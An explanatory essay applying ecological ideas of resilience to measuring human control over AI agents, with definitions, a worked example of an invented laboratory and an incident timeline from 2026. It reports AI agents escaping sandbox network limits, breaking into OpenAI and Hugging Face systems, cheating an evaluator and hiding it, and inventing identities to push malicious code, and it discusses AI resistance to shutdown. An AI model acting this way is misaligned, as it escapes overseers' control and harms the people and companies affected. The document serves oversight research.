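# Engineering and ecological resilience as measures of human control over AI

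## Two meanings of resilience, and what each says about control

Resilience is a system's capacity to cope with a disturbance, an event that pushes it away from its usual state. Ecologists use the word in two standard senses. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its usual state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is the size of disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different regime, a pattern of behaviour that the system's own feedbacks keep in place. A system can have high resilience in one sense and low resilience in the other. For example, a pond that clears within days of every storm has high engineering resilience, but its ecological resilience is low if one heavy load of fertilizer could turn it green for decades.

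The same two questions arise about human control of artificial intelligence. Companies now let AI systems work as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and someone has to judge how secure the control over them is. The obvious evidence is the record of past incidents. If an agent did something nobody had authorized and staff stopped it in ten minutes, the record shows how quickly they responded, but not how large an incident they could have handled. Ecologists have studied the difference between speed of recovery and the size of disturbance a system can withstand since the 1970s, but measuring AI oversight in their terms is not an established practice, and any ideas that carry over do so by analogy.

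### Where the two meanings come from

The distinction goes back to the ecologist C. S. Holling. Ecologists had inherited from physics a habit of studying systems near equilibrium, the balanced state into which they settle, partly because the mathematics is easier there. Holling (1973) thought this habit drew attention away from whether a system persists at all, and in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* he gave separate names to two properties. Stability was the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system was more stable if it returned faster and fluctuated less. Resilience was the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships between populations.

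Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on fir trees in eastern Canada. It is exceedingly rare between outbreaks, but during an outbreak it destroys most of the mature balsam fir. There had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Judged by constancy, the forest does very poorly. But the outbreaks keep the fir from crowding out the spruce and birch, and young fir then grows back, so the whole community persists. Holling concluded that the forest was resilient because it was unstable. Thirty years of survey data on Canadian forest insects showed a similar pattern. Populations in harsh climates swung widely and survived the extremes, while those in mild climates stayed more constant and coped worse with a freak year.

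Lake trout in Lake Michigan were the reverse case. From 1898 to 1940 the annual catch fluctuated around six million pounds. It then rose noticeably for four years before collapsing, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built, though there were still very few lampreys at the time. Holling argued that decades of fishing had used up the population's capacity to absorb further loss, while the catch showed no obvious sign of trouble. He thought some other surprise would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come.

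Catch records are weaker evidence than an experiment, and Holling warned that they exaggerate how abrupt such collapses were. Better evidence for a second regime is that other Great Lakes stocks, including sturgeon, herring and whitefish, showed no sign of returning to their old numbers after fishing eased. The sturgeon's failure to recover proves little because they breed slowly, but that of the herring and whitefish is harder to explain without a second regime.

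Stuart Pimm, another ecologist, used "resilience" for what Holling had called stability. *Return times and resilience*, a mathematical note comparing the two usages, quotes Pimm's 1991 wording: "how fast a variable that has been displaced from equilibrium returns to it". Holling traced this usage to earlier work, including a 1984 paper by Pimm. By the 1990s, the word had two meanings that could rank the same two lakes in opposite order.

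In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) gave the two meanings separate names. Engineering resilience refers to stability near an equilibrium, measured by resistance to disturbance and speed of return. Ecological resilience keeps the meaning Holling gave the word in 1973. He linked the engineering sense to efficiency of function, roughly how smoothly a system runs, and the ecological sense to existence of function, roughly whether it keeps running.

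The two meanings rest on different assumptions about how many stable states a system has. If it has only one, it always returns there eventually, so the only thing to measure is how long that takes. If it has several, it can recover quickly from many disturbances and still fail to recover from another. Holling thought engineers could reasonably assume a single state, since they often design systems to have only one. He objected to applying that assumption to fisheries, forests and grazing land, where managers who aimed for a constant yield had steadied production but made collapse more likely.

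### The ball in the valley

Ecologists usually explain these ideas with a ball in a valley, with a ridge on one side and another valley beyond it. The ball's position is the state of the system, which for a lake means the current amounts of algae, rooted plants and suspended mud. The lowest point of the valley, where the ball comes to rest, is the attractor. The basin is all the ground from which the ball would roll back to that point, and the top of the ridge is its edge. A disturbance is a kick to the ball, and the system keeps its regime as long as the ball stays in its valley. A slow variable is a condition that changes gradually and reshapes the ground, which can lower the ridge or bring it closer while the ball lies still.

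In *Ecological Resilience*, Gunderson (2000) illustrates the two meanings with a cup instead of a valley. The slope of the sides near the bottom determines how quickly the ball returns after a small kick, which is engineering resilience. The width at the top determines how far a kick can move the ball and still have it come back, which is ecological resilience. A ball in a narrow, steep pit returns at once from every tap but escapes after a moderate kick, while a ball in a broad, shallow bowl returns slowly from almost any kick.

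A shallow lake is a real example of a system with two valleys. In the clear-water regime, as Gunderson describes it, rooted plants hold the sediment and nutrients in place, which keeps the water clear enough for the plants to grow. In the turbid regime, wind stirs up the bare sediment, and mud and algae block the light that plants would need to take root and stop the stirring. Each regime sustains itself. Undoing the change that muddied the lake may not clear it, because the way back differs from the way in, a property called hysteresis.

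*Return times and resilience* explains why a fast return from small kicks reveals little about the ridge. Pimm's measure belongs to a simple model in which a deviation always shrinks by the same proportion per unit of time. In that model, losing nine tenths of a deviation takes as long after a large kick as after a small one, so a single number describes every recovery. This is exactly true only of the simple model, and in other systems it holds in the limit of very small kicks. Once the model includes a ridge, a ball that lands just short of the top lingers there before it rolls home, even if it returns quickly from small kicks, and a ball that lands beyond the top does not return at all. A long return time can therefore mean either that the valley floor is flat or that the kick nearly reached the top of the ridge. The note adds that some people confuse stability under small disturbances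 with stability under large ones, and that if the first guaranteed the second, nobody would ever need to take precautions.

The width of the basin is still not the whole of ecological resilience. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, divide the idea into components, three of which can be read from the valley. Latitude is the most a system can change before it loses its ability to recover. Resistance is how hard the system is to move. Precariousness is how close its present state lies to the edge. (The fourth component, panarchy, covers influences from larger and smaller scales, such as a market shift that upsets a local fishery.)

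"Basin width" refers only to latitude. Suppose a valley is ten metres across and the ball lies one metre from one ridge. The latitude is ten metres, but a two-metre push towards that ridge is enough to lose the ball. The disturbance a system can currently absorb therefore depends on its position and the direction of the push, as well as on the basin's width.

Resistance complicates the split between the two kinds of resilience. Only distance matters if a disturbance lifts the ball and puts it down somewhere else, but the height and steepness of the slope also matter if it pushes the ball uphill. Holling had allowed for this in 1973 with two measures of resilience, the area of the basin and the height of the lowest point on its rim above the equilibrium. Steep sides can therefore both speed the ball's return and make escape harder. Holling put resistance under engineering resilience in 1996,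 but in 2004 he and Walker listed it as a component of resilience in the broad sense, so the literature doesn't classify it consistently. Engineering and ecological resilience can be related in a particular system, but nobody can infer one from the other without knowing the shape of the basin.

The human body shows that a narrow margin is not always fatal. Birds and mammals keep their internal temperature within a narrow band whose average is close to the lethal limit. Holling collected figures on the range of internal temperature that different animals can survive, and found about 40 degrees centigrade for cold-blooded animals on land, 30 for those in water and 20 for warm-blooded animals. Tighter regulation did go with a smaller basin, but warm-blooded animals have still flourished. Walker and colleagues attribute this to resistance, because a hundred million years of selection have produced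 regulation strong enough to keep the body from crossing the threshold. They add that managed fisheries and modern farming lack this history and so cross thresholds more often. By the same reasoning, quick correction can make up for a small margin, but only against the kinds of disturbance that have already tested it. Arrangements for overseeing AI agents are much newer than modern farming, so they have had even less time to be tested.

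### The same two questions asked of AI

In human oversight of AI, the usual state is that AI systems act within what people have authorized and people can stop and correct them. A disturbance might be a burst of unauthorized agent activity, or the failure of a monitor, the person or program that watches the agents. Engineering resilience then measures how quickly people stop an unauthorized action and undo its effects. Ecological resilience measures how large a disturbance they could still recover from. The basin of control is the set of conditions from which humans would regain control with the means they have. Holling and Walker were writing about lakes, forests and the people who live off them, and these applications to AI oversight are not theirs.

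A company's staff might have cut off a misbehaving agent within five minutes on each of two hundred occasions, always one agent at a time. That is a good record, and it measures engineering resilience well, since it shows how quickly the staff regain control after a small disturbance. It doesn't show whether they could cope with a thousand agents misbehaving together while the monitor is down. That depends on ecological resilience, which is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before control is lost, and none of the two hundred incidents was large enough to test that limit.

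The best-known current definition of losing control also reflects the ecological meaning of resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the risks of general-purpose AI by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes loss-of-control scenarios as those in which AI systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control, with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". This definition sets no time limit for recovery. A three-week incident that ends in an easy, complete shutdown does not meet it, but an incident that is over in minutes does if it leaves copies of a system running where nobody can reach them. Delay can matter under this definition, but only by making it extremely costly or impossible to regain control.

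The phrase "extremely costly or impossible" also covers two different situations beyond the edge of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification of incidents on the difference between them. In the valley, "impossible" means that no available effort will get the ball back over the ridge. "Extremely costly" is closer to the case of a turbid lake that will not clear by itself but that managers might clear by locking up the phosphate with chemicals, a remedy Walker and colleagues mention. The edge of control therefore depends partly on how much people are able and willing to spend, as well as on technical facts about the AI.

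Other definitions agree to differing degrees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", so it too is concerned with recovery. The same is true of a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), under which the operator can no longer contain unintended outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) instead defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, whether or not they could later regain control. An agent that evaded its developers for an hour before they switched it off would meet this definition, even though, in terms of the valley, the ball moved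 a long way up the slope and came back.

Separating the two meanings of resilience makes some of the argument over whether loss of control is a threshold or a matter of degree look less serious. *Signals in the Noise* contrasts an older view, in which a capable system either remains under human control or does not, with its own view that loss of control varies in severity and in time. It notes that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail is technically a case of loss of control. How far a disturbance has pushed a system is a matter of degree, while whether the system will come back depends on whether it has crossed a threshold. Both views can therefore be right, provided that "loss of control" is not used for both things.

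It is harder to tell whether AI has a second valley, a regime of lost control that sustains itself. If it doesn't, ecological resilience has nothing to measure, and return time is the right and sufficient statistic. The Singapore Consensus lists autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown among the capabilities that researchers already examine as precursors to loss of control. A system that copied itself faster than people could delete the copies would have the kind of feedback that keeps a lake turbid. People might also lose control passively by handing decisions over to AI, and that state would sustain itself too if they lost the skill to take those decisions back. These are inferences from the theory, and no one has observed such a regime. The International AI Safety Report describes its loss-of-control scenarios as hypothesized and says that expert opinion on their likelihood varies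 greatly.

Allen, Garmestani and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological resilience*, a chapter on the governance of risk, consider it inappropriate to assume a single equilibrium in complex systems of people and nature. Applying this to AI relies on analogy, but it shifts some of the burden onto anyone who offers recovery times as proof of secure control. They are assuming a single equilibrium and should give a reason for it.

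None of these works on AI appears to report a measured basin of control, such as how many agents could go astray at once, or how long a monitor could fail, before people lost the means to recover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that much of the existing discussion does not define control. It cites a 2025 complaint that no actionable definition of loss of control existed, along with a proposal to grade cases by severity and persistence. Severity and persistence would fit the picture of a valley reasonably well, but they grade past events, while a basin concerns events that have not happened yet.

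### The complaint that resilience is too vague to measure

A sceptic may doubt that borrowing the word "resilience" will help. The ecologists Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax have objected that the word is now used too broadly for resilience to be measured, and engineers also struggle to define and measure it. In *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) collect five engineering definitions. One covers preventing something bad, keeping it from getting worse and recovering from it, while another requires only that a system maintain its capability in the face of adversity. They conclude that resiliency is still poorly defined and difficult to measure, and they find no unified way to measure even the return to normal performance.

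The complaint that "resilience" is vague is fair to the word in general use, but much less so to the two definitions of 1996. Speed of return is a rate or a time, and the size of disturbance absorbed before a change of regime is an amount, in the units of the disturbance. Observers who agree on the system, its usual state and the disturbance would know what to measure in either case, and could find out that they were wrong. The word becomes vague when it covers both quantities, or when it also includes prevention, adaptation and general good management. Walker and colleagues are partly responsible, since they define resilience as keeping "essentially the same function, structure, identity, and feedbacks" and think that definitions can be too narrow to be useful. That breadth may suit the study of whole regions and their economies, but it is a drawback in a claim that humans could regain control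 of a set of AI agents.

Resilience can be hard to measure even when it is defined precisely. Holling admitted in 1973 that his measures of resilience required an immense amount of knowledge about a system, and that ecologists would seldom have all of it. Ecological resilience is also harder to measure than engineering resilience. Small disturbances happen all the time, so people can observe how a system recovers from them, but an experiment can only find the largest disturbance a system can absorb by exceeding it.

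## Specifying what is controlled, by whom and against which disturbance

Measuring either kind of resilience requires first specifying the system. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, put this requirement as the question "resilience of what, to what?" They compared the farmed lake districts around the Great Lakes with the sheep country of western New South Wales. For a lake, they asked how resilient the clear-water state was to a short-term pulse of phosphorus, the nutrient that feeds algae. In their model, they measured this as the distance between the lake's stable phosphorus level and the threshold, in units of phosphorus concentration. For the sheep country, they asked how grassland coped with short-term changes in climate, grazing and fire, and measured this in mass of grass roots per area. Because the units differ, the two figures can't be used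 to rank one place against the other.

Whether the sheep country was resilient also depends on which part of it is meant. Heavy grazing and the end of regular burning let shrubs crowd out the grass, and wool production fell. Some farmers then switched to goats, which eat shrubs, as goat meat became more valuable. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that livestock farming there was probably resilient even though wool production was not. A company's claim that it kept control of its AI through an incident could be just as ambiguous. The company might have kept control of its agents by abandoning the project, or saved the project but lost track of some agents.

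Specifying resilience for AI oversight requires four choices. The boundary determines which agents, computers and people belong to the system. The state variable measures how far the system has moved from its usual state. The disturbance needs a description and a unit of size. The criterion is a rule for when control counts as lost. Ecologists with a good model of a lake can skip the last choice because they can calculate the threshold from the model's equations. Nobody has such equations for AI oversight, so someone has to write the rule before an incident. Otherwise, a company can set the threshold just beyond whatever happened, so that the incident doesn't count as a loss of control.

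The size of a disturbance is different from how far it moves the system, though the two are easy to confuse. If a monitor fails for six hours, the size of the disturbance is six hours, and the displacement is the number of agents that have exceeded their authority by the end. That might be five agents at a laboratory with tight permissions and two hundred at one with looser permissions. The first laboratory has more of what Walker and colleagues call resistance.

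### One job, one laboratory, one society

The system's boundary has to include people as well as machines. Carpenter and colleagues note that restored lakes often stay clear only because managers keep intervening, and they don't count such a lake as resilient. Human oversight also always takes work, and by the same standard it would not count as resilience if the overseers were outside the boundary. Including them makes their stopping an agent one of the system's own feedbacks, like plants holding down the sediment of a lake.

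Definitions of lost control differ on who the controller is. The International AI Safety Report refers to systems outside "anyone's" control, so a case does not qualify if anyone, even an outsider, can still control the system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* refers only to the system's human operator. If an agent's cloud provider could stop it but its operator could not, the case would meet only the second definition.

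The narrowest useful system to study is one AI job, which consists of a task, the agents working on it, their permissions and the person in charge. An observer could count the unauthorized actions that nobody has yet stopped or undone. A suitable disturbance would be a misleading instruction or an open internet connection that was supposed to be closed.

At the level of a laboratory, the system includes all its agents, its computers and accounts, and the staff who watch them. One natural state variable is the number of agents acting outside their authority at a given moment. Another is the share of the laboratory's computing power that staff can confirm they control.

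For a society, the state variable might be the share of critical functions, such as hospitals and payments, that could run for a month without AI. Counts of reported incidents are easier to obtain. The Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. That figure is a poor state variable because it measures how often disturbances occur and get reported. A society could have many incidents and recover easily from all of them.

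The severity of the same event can differ greatly between levels. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly, reviews the evidence. The event was a full loss of control at the level of the job itself, because the agents cheated the evaluator and tried to hide it, and nobody stopped them in time to save the test. For OpenAI it was a large deviation from which the company recovered. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described it as OpenAI losing control of a big chunk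 of its computing infrastructure. For society it was a small deviation, since the share of hospitals or payment systems able to run without AI would hardly have changed.

Conversely, if ten thousand firms each hand one more routine decision to AI, every firm may keep full control of its own work, but together they could leave a country unable to run its payments without AI.

A system can also appear resilient because someone outside the boundary helped. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a region that survives drought on supplies from the state, which works until too many regions need them at once. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in a cyber evaluation took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October opinion piece in Eurasia Review, recounts that one agent tried to get malicious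 code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval. A maintainer of the project refused the code. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, but the maintainer's refusal was not one of its safeguards. Anyone measuring the institute's resilience should either leave that refusal out or widen the boundary to include people who review code for public projects.

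### When control counts as lost

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main case. They grade events by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

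To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Eight of the 12 fell under bounded loss and four, all of them extinctions, under strict loss. They set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion, a 2011 US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. Because the scenarios come from the literature, the grouping reflects what writers have in mind when they discuss loss of control and is weak evidence of how AI incidents actually cluster.

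Persistence is the more important axis for ecological resilience, but it is the weakest part of the method. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate it separately, so they used the same estimate for both axes, reasoning that the two were roughly equivalent for these scenarios. The graph therefore cannot show an AI system that does $2 billion of damage in a minute and then obeys a stop order, or one that does almost no harm but that nobody can remove. The second case is much closer to a lost regime. The $1.4 billion line is also too high for a single laboratory, because nearly every incident there would count as a deviation. Apollo's degrees are more useful at the level of a society.

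The UN panel's definition works better for a laboratory. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's brief, defines control as lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that a broad reading of the EU phrase would already cover a coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions, and they reject that reading. The panel's wording raises the same problem. "Cannot direct, constrain or stop" ordinarily means that all three have failed, so an agent that ignored an instruction but could easily be switched off would not count as a loss of control. If one failure is enough, ordinary software agents meet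 the definition every week. The definition also needs a number for "reliably", such as 999 successful stop orders out of 1,000.

Neither definition includes a deadline, but the Eurasia Review piece on military systems proposes that people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorized action within the time the task requires. That time must cover detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the order and confirming that it worked. By this test OpenAI lost control of its July evaluation, because the agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

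A deadline belongs in the criterion only where something irreversible happens when it passes. Including one makes speed part of the criterion, which may seem to merge the two kinds of resilience, and for some jobs they should merge. If an agent is about to send a payment that nobody can reverse, the system crosses the edge when the payment is sent, and stopping the agent an hour later recovers nothing. If staff can undo everything the agent does, a late response costs money but doesn't take the system over an edge.

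The same piece distinguishes failed control from unverified control, where records are missing or unreliable. A gap in the logs should therefore be recorded as an unknown number of unauthorized agents, although it is easy to record it as zero.

### Whether control has an edge at all

Some people doubt that there is a threshold at which humans lose control of AI. *Signals in the Noise* cites a 2025 argument that small improvements in AI could wear away human influence over society without any AI seeking power. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a creeping problem because it may be hard to say when it happened. If each step away from control were as easy to reverse as the one before, control would decline gradually, without a basin of attraction or a threshold.

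Gradual causes can still have abrupt effects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of minor disruptions that weakens resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Similarly, in the lake model that Carpenter and colleagues use, phosphorus builds up slowly in the soil and sediment while the basin of attraction for the clear-water state shrinks, until one heavy runoff turns the lake turbid.

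Their model also shows when the doubters would be right. If the sediment holds little phosphorus, the lake returns to clear water from any starting point, so there is no edge and Carpenter and colleagues call its resilience infinite. If the sediment holds a lot, the clear state no longer exists and its resilience is zero. There is an edge at a measurable distance only between these extremes. "Control has no basin" could therefore mean that no shock can take control away, or that control has already gone. Which of these applies, if either, is an empirical question, and the answer can change as conditions do.

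AI may also change too fast for any steady state to form. Carpenter and colleagues would partly agree, since they hold that companies, economies and societies do not tend towards equilibrium. They still calculate basins by treating the slow variables as fixed and studying the fast ones, but they warn that the slow variables keep changing and that even a slight change in one can sharply reduce resilience.

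This method is reasonable when recovery is much faster than the change in conditions. A laboratory may clear up an incident in hours and keep the same model and permissions for weeks. Its basin of control can be real for those weeks, but a measurement of it no longer applies once the model is replaced. A society that has lost the skill to run its hospitals without AI might need years to rebuild it, and AI would change several times meanwhile. The objection mostly succeeds for a whole society, where a claim to have measured a stable basin would need far stronger support than a laboratory's claim.

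One sign that an edge exists is that two shocks of slightly different size, under the same conditions, lead to lasting and very different outcomes. Another is hysteresis, where undoing the cause does not undo the effect. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of people who come to depend on AI, predicts that human capability will drop abruptly once AI performance passes a critical level, and that it will recover along a different path after people remove the AI. These are model results, not observations, but a hospital or an airline could test the second prediction by temporarily switching off an AI tool and tracking how staff skills return. A single sudden collapse would be much weaker evidence of an edge, because a sudden change in conditions can cause one even in a system with no edge.

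Even without an edge, overseers can measure the largest shock from which they recover within a set time and at a set cost. This figure is useful for planning and requires no theory of regimes. It depends on the limits chosen, and the way it changes with the time limit can help reveal an edge. Suppose, for illustration, that staff can stop 20 agents an hour and unauthorized activity doesn't spread. They can clear 480 agents in 24 hours and 960 in 48, so doubling the time limit doubles the shock they can handle. If activity does spread, and beyond 100 agents it spreads faster than staff can stop it, the largest recoverable shock stays below 100 however long the limit. A figure that levels off as the time limit grows points to an edge, provided that the staff's tools and the other conditions stay the same. This test follows from the definition of an edge.

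### The basin of corrigibility

AI safety researchers already use "basin" in a different sense, when discussing corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it or switch it off, and helps them find its faults. *Corrigibility*, a 2017 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argued that a sufficiently corrigible AI would tend to become more so, because it would help its overseers remove its remaining flaws. Developers would then only need to get the AI into this basin, by making it corrigible enough to help them with the rest. Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky think an AI is more likely to move away from corrigibility. An AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist correction and shutdown, since either could prevent it from reaching the goal.

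Christiano's basin is a set of dispositions an AI might have. The basin of control is a set of situations from which people could regain control, and it depends on staff, permissions and computers as well as on the AI. A perfectly corrigible agent could be out of control if its overseers had lost their only means of sending it instructions, while a hostile agent on an isolated machine with a working power switch could be well within the basin of control. The two basins are connected because agents that obey stop orders leave staff with much less to do. But a laboratory that recovers from a thousand unauthorized agents hasn't shown that its agents are corrigible, and training a more corrigible agent doesn't show how many failures the laboratory's staff could handle.

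### A specification for an invented laboratory

Tarn is an invented laboratory that runs 1,000 AI agents on its own computers. Its specification might look like this.

| Choice | Tarn's answer |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The 1,000 agents, the computers and accounts that Tarn owns, one automated monitor and 12 on-call staff |
| Means of control | Staff can withdraw an agent's access, stop it and restore what it changed |
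| State variable | The number of agents acting outside their written permissions, counted every five minutes from logs that agents cannot edit |
| Usual state | At most one such agent at a time |
| Disturbances | A burst, measured in agents that exceed their permissions at the same moment; a monitor failure, measured in hours |
| Criterion for lost control | The count will not return to the usual state unless Tarn shuts down all its computers |
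| Measure if there is no edge | The largest burst from which staff return to the usual state within 24 hours and for less than $1 million |
| Conditions held fixed | The AI model, the permissions and the staffing; a change in any of them requires a new measurement |

The criterion is the most debatable entry. Tarn can almost always cut the power, and if that counted as an ordinary means of control, its basin would include nearly everything that could happen on its own machines. Readers could then learn nothing about the monitor or the staff from the figure. Tarn treats a full shutdown as too disruptive because it would stop all the laboratory's useful work, so control is "lost" here when regaining it would be extremely disruptive, even if possible. On Apollo's scale, the same event would probably be a deviation.

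An agent that copies itself to another company's servers is then outside the boundary. Tarn's staff cannot stop it there, and the count would wrongly fall when it left. Tarn needs a separate specification for that case that lists the other company as one of the controllers.

The table also leaves out how many agents the staff can stop in an hour and how quickly unauthorized activity spreads. Tarn cannot choose these numbers, so it has to measure them.

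## Measuring how fast control returns

The simplest measure of engineering resilience is the return rate. Let x be the size of a deviation, such as the number of agents acting outside their permissions. If x shrinks by the same proportion every minute, its size after t minutes is

x(t) = x₀ e^(−rt)

where x₀ is the starting size and r is the return rate. The half-life, the time in which the deviation halves, is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. Suppose that 40 agents at Tarn, the invented laboratory, exceed their permissions, and that staff cut the number to 20 in ten minutes and to 10 in twenty. The half-life is then ten minutes and r is 0.069 per minute. To find r in a real log, an analyst can plot the natural logarithm of the count against time. If the points lie on a straight line, its slope is −r. If they curve, no single rate describes the recovery.

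The return time of a finite shock is how long the system takes to get back to its usual state. People have to set a threshold for that state, because a deviation that shrinks exponentially never reaches zero. Tarn counts one unauthorized agent at a time as its usual state, so a burst of 40 takes ln 40 / r, or 53 minutes, to clear. A burst of 80 takes 63 minutes, one half-life longer, if staff can work on every agent at once. If they can stop only a fixed number an hour, a burst twice as large takes about twice as long.

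Many real incidents involve a single agent, so there is no curve to fit, but the rate can still describe many such incidents together. If staff have the same chance of stopping the agent in every minute, the share of incidents still open after t minutes is e^(−rt). Half of them end within ln 2 / r, and the mean duration is 1 / r. With Tarn's rate, the median is ten minutes and the mean is a little over fourteen. But that chance probably changes over time. If nobody notices an incident in its first hour, the monitor may be unable to detect it, and it could run for weeks.

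The return rate also leaves out the wait before anyone acts, so a useful measurement of recovery has to cover both the wait and the decline. If Tarn's monitor raises its alert six hours after the burst of 40 and the count stays at 40 until then, the return time is 6 hours and 53 minutes instead of 53 minutes, but r is still 0.069. If the activity spreads during the wait, the delay also brings the system closer to the edge.

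### A stage-by-stage clock

Overseers can do this by noting the time at seven points in every incident. The list below is an illustration, not an industry standard.

| Point | What to note |
|---|---|
| Onset | The first unauthorized action, which investigators usually have to reconstruct from logs |
| Detection | The first alert, or the first time a person notices the activity |
| Acknowledgement | Someone responsible for responding confirms that they have seen it |
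| Decision | A person or an automatic rule orders a stop, or a person decides against one |
| Stop | The agents can take no further unauthorized action |
| Removal | Staff have cleared away the accounts, files and running copies that the agents left behind |
| Restored operation | Normal work has resumed and the usual state has lasted for a set period |

Each of the six intervals between the seven points should have its own figure, because the remedies differ and a single total doesn't show which one a laboratory needs. A laboratory that detects incidents late needs better monitoring. One that detects them early but is slow to decide needs clearer rules about who may stop a job, and one that decides quickly but can't carry out the decision needs better tools.

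The stop time should come from records of what the agents did, because a system can confirm a stop while an agent is still acting. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which an operator suspends the AI's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but the AI had delegated work to a second agent, which keeps changing shipments through another service.

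### The incidents of 2026

Four incidents from 2026 show how much of this timeline outsiders can reconstruct. A dash means the cited accounts give no separate time. Times of day are in UTC.

| | OpenAI: administrator access | OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | UK AI Security Institute: cyber evaluation | OpenAI: September training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | At least 2 unauthorized administrator accounts | Code run on 41 Hugging Face server workers | 19 events | At least 20 queries to an outside chatbot |
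| Onset | 26 June, 20:15 | 8 July, 00:06 | Between 25 and 28 July | — |
| Detection | 27 June | 19 July, 12:03 | 28 July | Alert from a monitor |
| Acknowledgement | — | — | — | Within 3 minutes |
| Decision | 27 June, against a stop; 5 July, for one | — | — | — |
| Stop | 5 July | Began 19 July, 17:37 | Within about an hour of detection | About 2.5 hours later, by hand |
| Removal | 5 and 6 July | Began 20 July | — | — |
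| Restored operation | 7 July | Evaluation still off in the August account | — | OpenAI will not resume training this model |

The times for the administrator access and the Hugging Face intrusion come from OpenAI's technical report on both incidents. For the British evaluation, OpenAI (2026) relayed what the institute had told it on 3 August, six days after the institute detected the activity. The September figures come from press accounts of OpenAI's disclosure. Doan's Bloomberg article, *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes and that someone stopped the run by hand after more than two hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* puts the stop at around 2.5 hours. OpenAI is the main source for all four columns and has an interest in making its response look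 quick, although it brought in outside experts to check key findings on the July intrusion.

The administrator access incident shows why the record should include a decision not to stop. The alert came at most 28 hours after onset, and staff investigated it. The on-call responders then advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The activity continued until the affected system failed late on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. Detection took only a small part of the roughly nine days from onset to stop.

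OpenAI brought a rebuilt system online early on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At six minutes past midnight on 8 July, agents had outside access again. If recovery is complete when work resumes, OpenAI recovered from the first incident in eleven days and then had a second one. If recovery counts only once the usual state has held for a week, there was a single incident, which ran for about 23 days before OpenAI began the stop of 19 July. The one-week threshold is arbitrary, but without some minimum period, a system that keeps relapsing will appear to recover quickly and often.

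### How the choice of clock changes the result

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off any of its research jobs. Every job has an identity number. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room, which denies permission if someone has stopped the job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, OpenAI says a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an instruction to stop it. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, which lets the software briefly reuse an earlier permission instead of checking each time, and hopes to reduce the delay to zero.

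This is useful, especially because it doesn't depend on the job obeying an order to shut down. But the 35 seconds cover only the time from instruction to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that they start only after someone or something has decided to intervene. It adds that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system under different conditions and no count of how often it has stopped a job. The figure is so far a design limit, while the other times in the 2026 record come from incidents.

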